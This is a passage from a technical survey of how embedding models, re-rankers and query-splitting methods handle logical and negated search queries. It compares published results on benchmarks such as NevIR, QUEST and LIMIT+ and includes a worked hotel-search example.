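| Binding, CLEVR-bind | 20.2 | 39.9 | 25 |
| Binding, natural colours (NCD) | 63.1 | 95.7 | 50 |
| Binding, ARO attribution | 61.8 | 68.1 | 50 |
| Position, WhatsUp | 30.5 | 63.7 | 25 |
| Negation, NegBench on COCO | 41.5 | 48.6 | 25 |

The gain on CLEVR-bind is large, but the method still gets three out of five examples wrong. NegCLIP, which uses ordinary single vectors but was trained on similar altered captions, scored higher on ARO (72.4%).

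The negation result depends heavily on the training data. A version of the network trained on computer-generated images scored 38.8% on NegBench, below plain CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues' best retrained model, which was a different version of CLIP, had reached 54.4% with ordinary cosine similarity.

Long, natural captions are also a weak point. On SugarCrepe's captions with two objects swapped, CLIP scored 60.2% and the version trained on computer-generated images scored 59.8%. Another version, which uses a language model to simplify the captions and find words that need a fixed row, scored 63.8%.

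Scoring a 10-token caption against an image of 196 patches takes 1,960 cosines and a pass through the network. Because the final score is not a dot product, a standard vector index can't find the highest-scoring image. The method is therefore better suited to reordering a short list than to searching a large collection.

### Reading both texts together

Cross-encoders and language-model re-rankers have the same limitation on a larger scale. At the speed Reimers and Gurevych measured for BERT, scoring one pair takes about 4.7 milliseconds, so 100 documents would take half a second and a million would take 78 minutes. Search systems therefore run a faster search first and give the re-ranker only the top results, which means the re-ranker can't recover a document that the first search missed.

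How much the first search limits a re-ranker depends on the query. In Bian and colleagues' experiment with NevIR, both of the nearly identical paragraphs were among the first 20 results for 96% of queries, so the re-ranker could almost always have put the right one first. Qwen3-14B corrected the order for 753 queries and made a correct order wrong for 65. The BGE cross-encoder corrected slightly more, 788, but made 310 wrong. But on QUEST, the best first searches find only 42% of the right pages within 100 results, so even a perfect re-ranker working on those 100 could not recover the other 58%.

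Reading the full text also doesn't guarantee that a model handles "not" correctly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same, now wrong, answer to the second between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell from 61% for the smallest to 37% for the largest.

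Yoon and colleagues traced the cause in four of the open models. Negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthens a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris". If the model is very confident in the original answer, the weakening may not be enough to suppress it. The more confident the models had been in that answer, the more often they repeated it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

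These rates don't carry over directly to search. A re-ranker only has to judge whether a given text meets a condition, not come up with an alternative, and few people would search for what is not the capital of Spain. The best re-rankers also do far better on NevIR than bi-encoders. But the study does show that a model can process the word "not" together with the surrounding text and still answer as if the word were absent.

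### Splitting the query into separate searches

Another approach is to handle the logic outside the embedding model. A program or language model splits "A and B but not C" into three searches, and ordinary set operations combine the results. This applies the logic exactly, but each search can still miss relevant documents or return irrelevant ones.

Suppose that someone wants a hotel near the beach with parking but no pool. The table shows how similar six hotel pages are to the searches "near the beach", "parking" and "pool":

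| Hotel | Beach | Parking | Pool | Should it be returned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Brisa | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | No, it has a pool |
| Cala | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.52 | No, it has a pool, mentioned briefly |
| Duna | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | Yes, the page explains that there is no pool |
| Faro | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | Yes, it has parking, mentioned briefly |
| Gala | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.80 | No, it is far from the beach and has a pool |

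With a threshold of 0.6 for each search, the sets are:

- Beach: Alba, Brisa, Cala, Duna, Faro
- Parking: Gala, Alba, Brisa, Duna, Cala
- Pool: Gala, Brisa, Duna

The first two sets share Alba, Brisa, Cala and Duna, and removing the third set leaves Alba and Cala. Alba is a correct result, but Cala should have been excluded, and Duna and Faro are missing. Lowering the parking threshold to 0.45 would add Faro, but in a large collection it would also add many hotels without parking. No threshold for "pool" works for both Cala and Duna, because Duna's page, which says the hotel has no pool, is more similar to "pool" than Cala's page is.

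If the parking search misses a hotel, the system loses a possible answer, but if the search for the excluded feature, a pool, misses one, the system can return a hotel that the person ruled out. Suppose that 100 hotels are near the beach and have parking, half of them also have a pool, and the beach, parking and pool searches each independently find 80% of the hotels they should. The system then returns 32 of the 50 right hotels (0.8 × 0.8 × 50), along with about 6 hotels that have a pool (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 50). Stopping the pool search after a fixed number of results is even riskier, because the system then fails to exclude any pool hotel below the cut-off.

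### Filters and hybrid search

A filter avoids the thresholds if the collection has a suitable field, such as "pool: yes" or "pool: no". *From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a question into a sequence of database steps, including filters on a column and the union, intersection or difference of earlier results. A correct plan excludes exactly the right hotels if the records are also correct. But the language model can get the plan wrong, and records can be incomplete, so an empty pool field doesn't mean that the hotel has no pool.

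Hybrid search combines vector and keyword results, so a document with the exact words of the query can make up for a low vector score. The version that Bian and colleagues used on NevIR ignores vector scores below 0.30, rescales each list of scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with fixed weights. This doesn't address negation, because the result is another weighted sum, in which a mention of the excluded thing still counts in a document's favour.

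### Combining scores instead of sets

Combining scores avoids deciding which documents are in each set. In *Enhancing Retrieval Systems with Inference-Time Logical Reasoning*, Faltings, Wei and Bao (2025) have a language model rewrite a question as a formula such as "vitamin D benefits" AND NOT "bone health". The system computes each document's cosine with every term, then multiplies scores for "and", adds them for "or" and uses 1 − x for "not". A page with cosines of 0.8 for "vitamin D benefits" and 0.7 for "bone health" gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, while one with 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Besides the rewriting, the extra computation is one comparison per term for every document.

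The next table shows their results with one embedding model for three-term queries on NFCorpus, a medical collection. Results are measured in nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

| Method | No negation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Language model reasons about the question first | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
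| Formula | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The formula improves retrieval for queries containing "not" but slightly worsens it for other queries, which Faltings and colleagues suspect is partly because cosines for different terms aren't on a common scale. The formula's advantage also depends on the embedder. With a small OpenAI model, the reasoning-first method beat the formula on all three collections they tested. The evaluation probably favours the formula, because the same language model, Llama 3, wrote the questions from logical templates, turned them back into formulas and judged which documents were relevant.

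A simpler method is to subtract only what the person wants to exclude. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, have a language model pick out the unwanted part of a query, here called t, and rank each document d by

s(d, q) − β s(d, t)

where q is the whole query, s is the rescaled cosine and β sets the strength of the penalty. On ExcluIR, a large OpenAI embedder placed the right document in its first five results for 94.0% of queries, but the excluded document was there too for 88.6%. With β at 0.3, these figures were 93.9% and 54.4%. With β at 1, the excluded document almost disappeared from the results of all four embedders tested, but so did a tenth or more of the right ones. The method fails when a right answer mentions the excluded thing in passing, such as a film page that lists an excluded actor.

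This method runs an extra search but still ranks texts as a single query vector could. Because dot products are additive, subtracting the scores gives the same ranking as searching once with a weighted version of q − βt. (The rescaling only changes the weights.) The method is therefore the plain subtraction discussed earlier, except that a language model finds what to subtract and the full query is kept. Its improvement is evidence that there is often a better query vector than the one the encoder produces.

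Splitting a query can worsen retrieval when all its conditions are joined by "and". *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested queries with up to ten conditions. On queries with four conditions, a small Qwen3 embedder scored 85.4 out of 100 on nDCG with the whole query, 82.5 with the query split into pairs of conditions, and 67.6 with each condition separate. A single condition matches far more documents than the whole query does, including many that fail the other conditions.

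Splitting the query for the re-ranker, by contrast, raised scores by 3.9 to 7.6 points over re-ranking with the whole query when the query had at least four conditions. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend searching with the full text and splitting it only afterwards. Splitting requires more computation, though. Ten conditions in groups of two or three make at least four parts, so re-ranking 50 documents takes at least 200 passes through the model instead of 50.

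### The approaches compared on QUEST and LIMIT+

Most of these studies use their own test sets, which makes their results hard to compare. *QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) provides a common one based on Wikipedia. Its creators automatically combined categories into requests such as "shorebirds that are not sandpipers", which crowdworkers then reworded and checked. Search systems did especially poorly on requests with "and" or "not", and worse still on requests that combined the two.

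Degenhart and colleagues ran several kinds of system on QUEST and on LIMIT+, their collection of invented people and compound queries. The table shows the percentage of right answers within the first 100 results:

| System | How it works | QUEST | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keywords | 19.7 | 83.7 |
| Search-R1 | A language model rewrites the query for repeated BM25 searches | 22.8 | 82.9 |
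| SPLADE | Learned weights for words, including related ones | 39.3 | 61.4 |
| Set-Comp | Adds and subtracts SPLADE vectors | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 29.4 | 73.3 |
| GritLM | One vector per text | 41.9 | 9.4 |
| LogiCoL | One vector per text, trained on logical queries | 41.9 | 1.7 |

None of the systems does well on both LIMIT+ and QUEST. Late interaction is far better than single vectors on LIMIT+, where the answer depends on finding particular words, but worse than most recent single-vector models on QUEST, where a page may belong to a category without using its name. Training on logic may also fail to carry over from one benchmark to the other. *LogiCoL* (2025) trains a model on batches that combine "A and B" with "A but not B" and with A and B alone, so that it must learn to distinguish them. With 110 million parameters, the model matched the seven-billion-parameter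 GritLM on QUEST, whose style of query it was trained on, but found almost nothing on LIMIT+.

Set-Comp, the method from *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (2025), scores poorly overall, largely because adding vectors works badly for "and". For "A but not B", however, subtraction raised SPLADE's nDCG from 0.10 to 0.19 on QUEST and from 0.17 to 0.37 on LIMIT+. A system could therefore subtract what a query excludes and leave the rest of the query whole, as Kim and colleagues do.

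Degenhart and colleagues also tested re-rankers on short lists that contained every right answer and ten wrong ones. GPT-Oss, an open language model from OpenAI, scored 0.89 on QUEST and 0.97 on LIMIT+, measured by nDCG over the first five results. They conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right documents, not judging them. But these lists make judging look easier than it is. A LIMIT+ list with 37 right answers, about the average, would score 0.79 in random order.

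The cross-encoder MonoT5 scored only 0.16 and 0.03. With ten wrong documents in the list, a random order would score at least 0.27 on average, however many right ones there are. Degenhart and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of capacity, but scores this far below chance suggest that something consistently pushed the right documents down, such as a preference for partial matches or an error in the set-up.

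OrLog provides the experiment's best evidence for splitting queries. It uses one language model to break the query into logical parts and a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate how well a document meets each part. It then combines the estimates using the rules of probability. OrLog scored 0.87 on QUEST and 0.92 on LIMIT+, while the same Qwen model scored 0.75 and 0.86 when it judged each document against the whole query.
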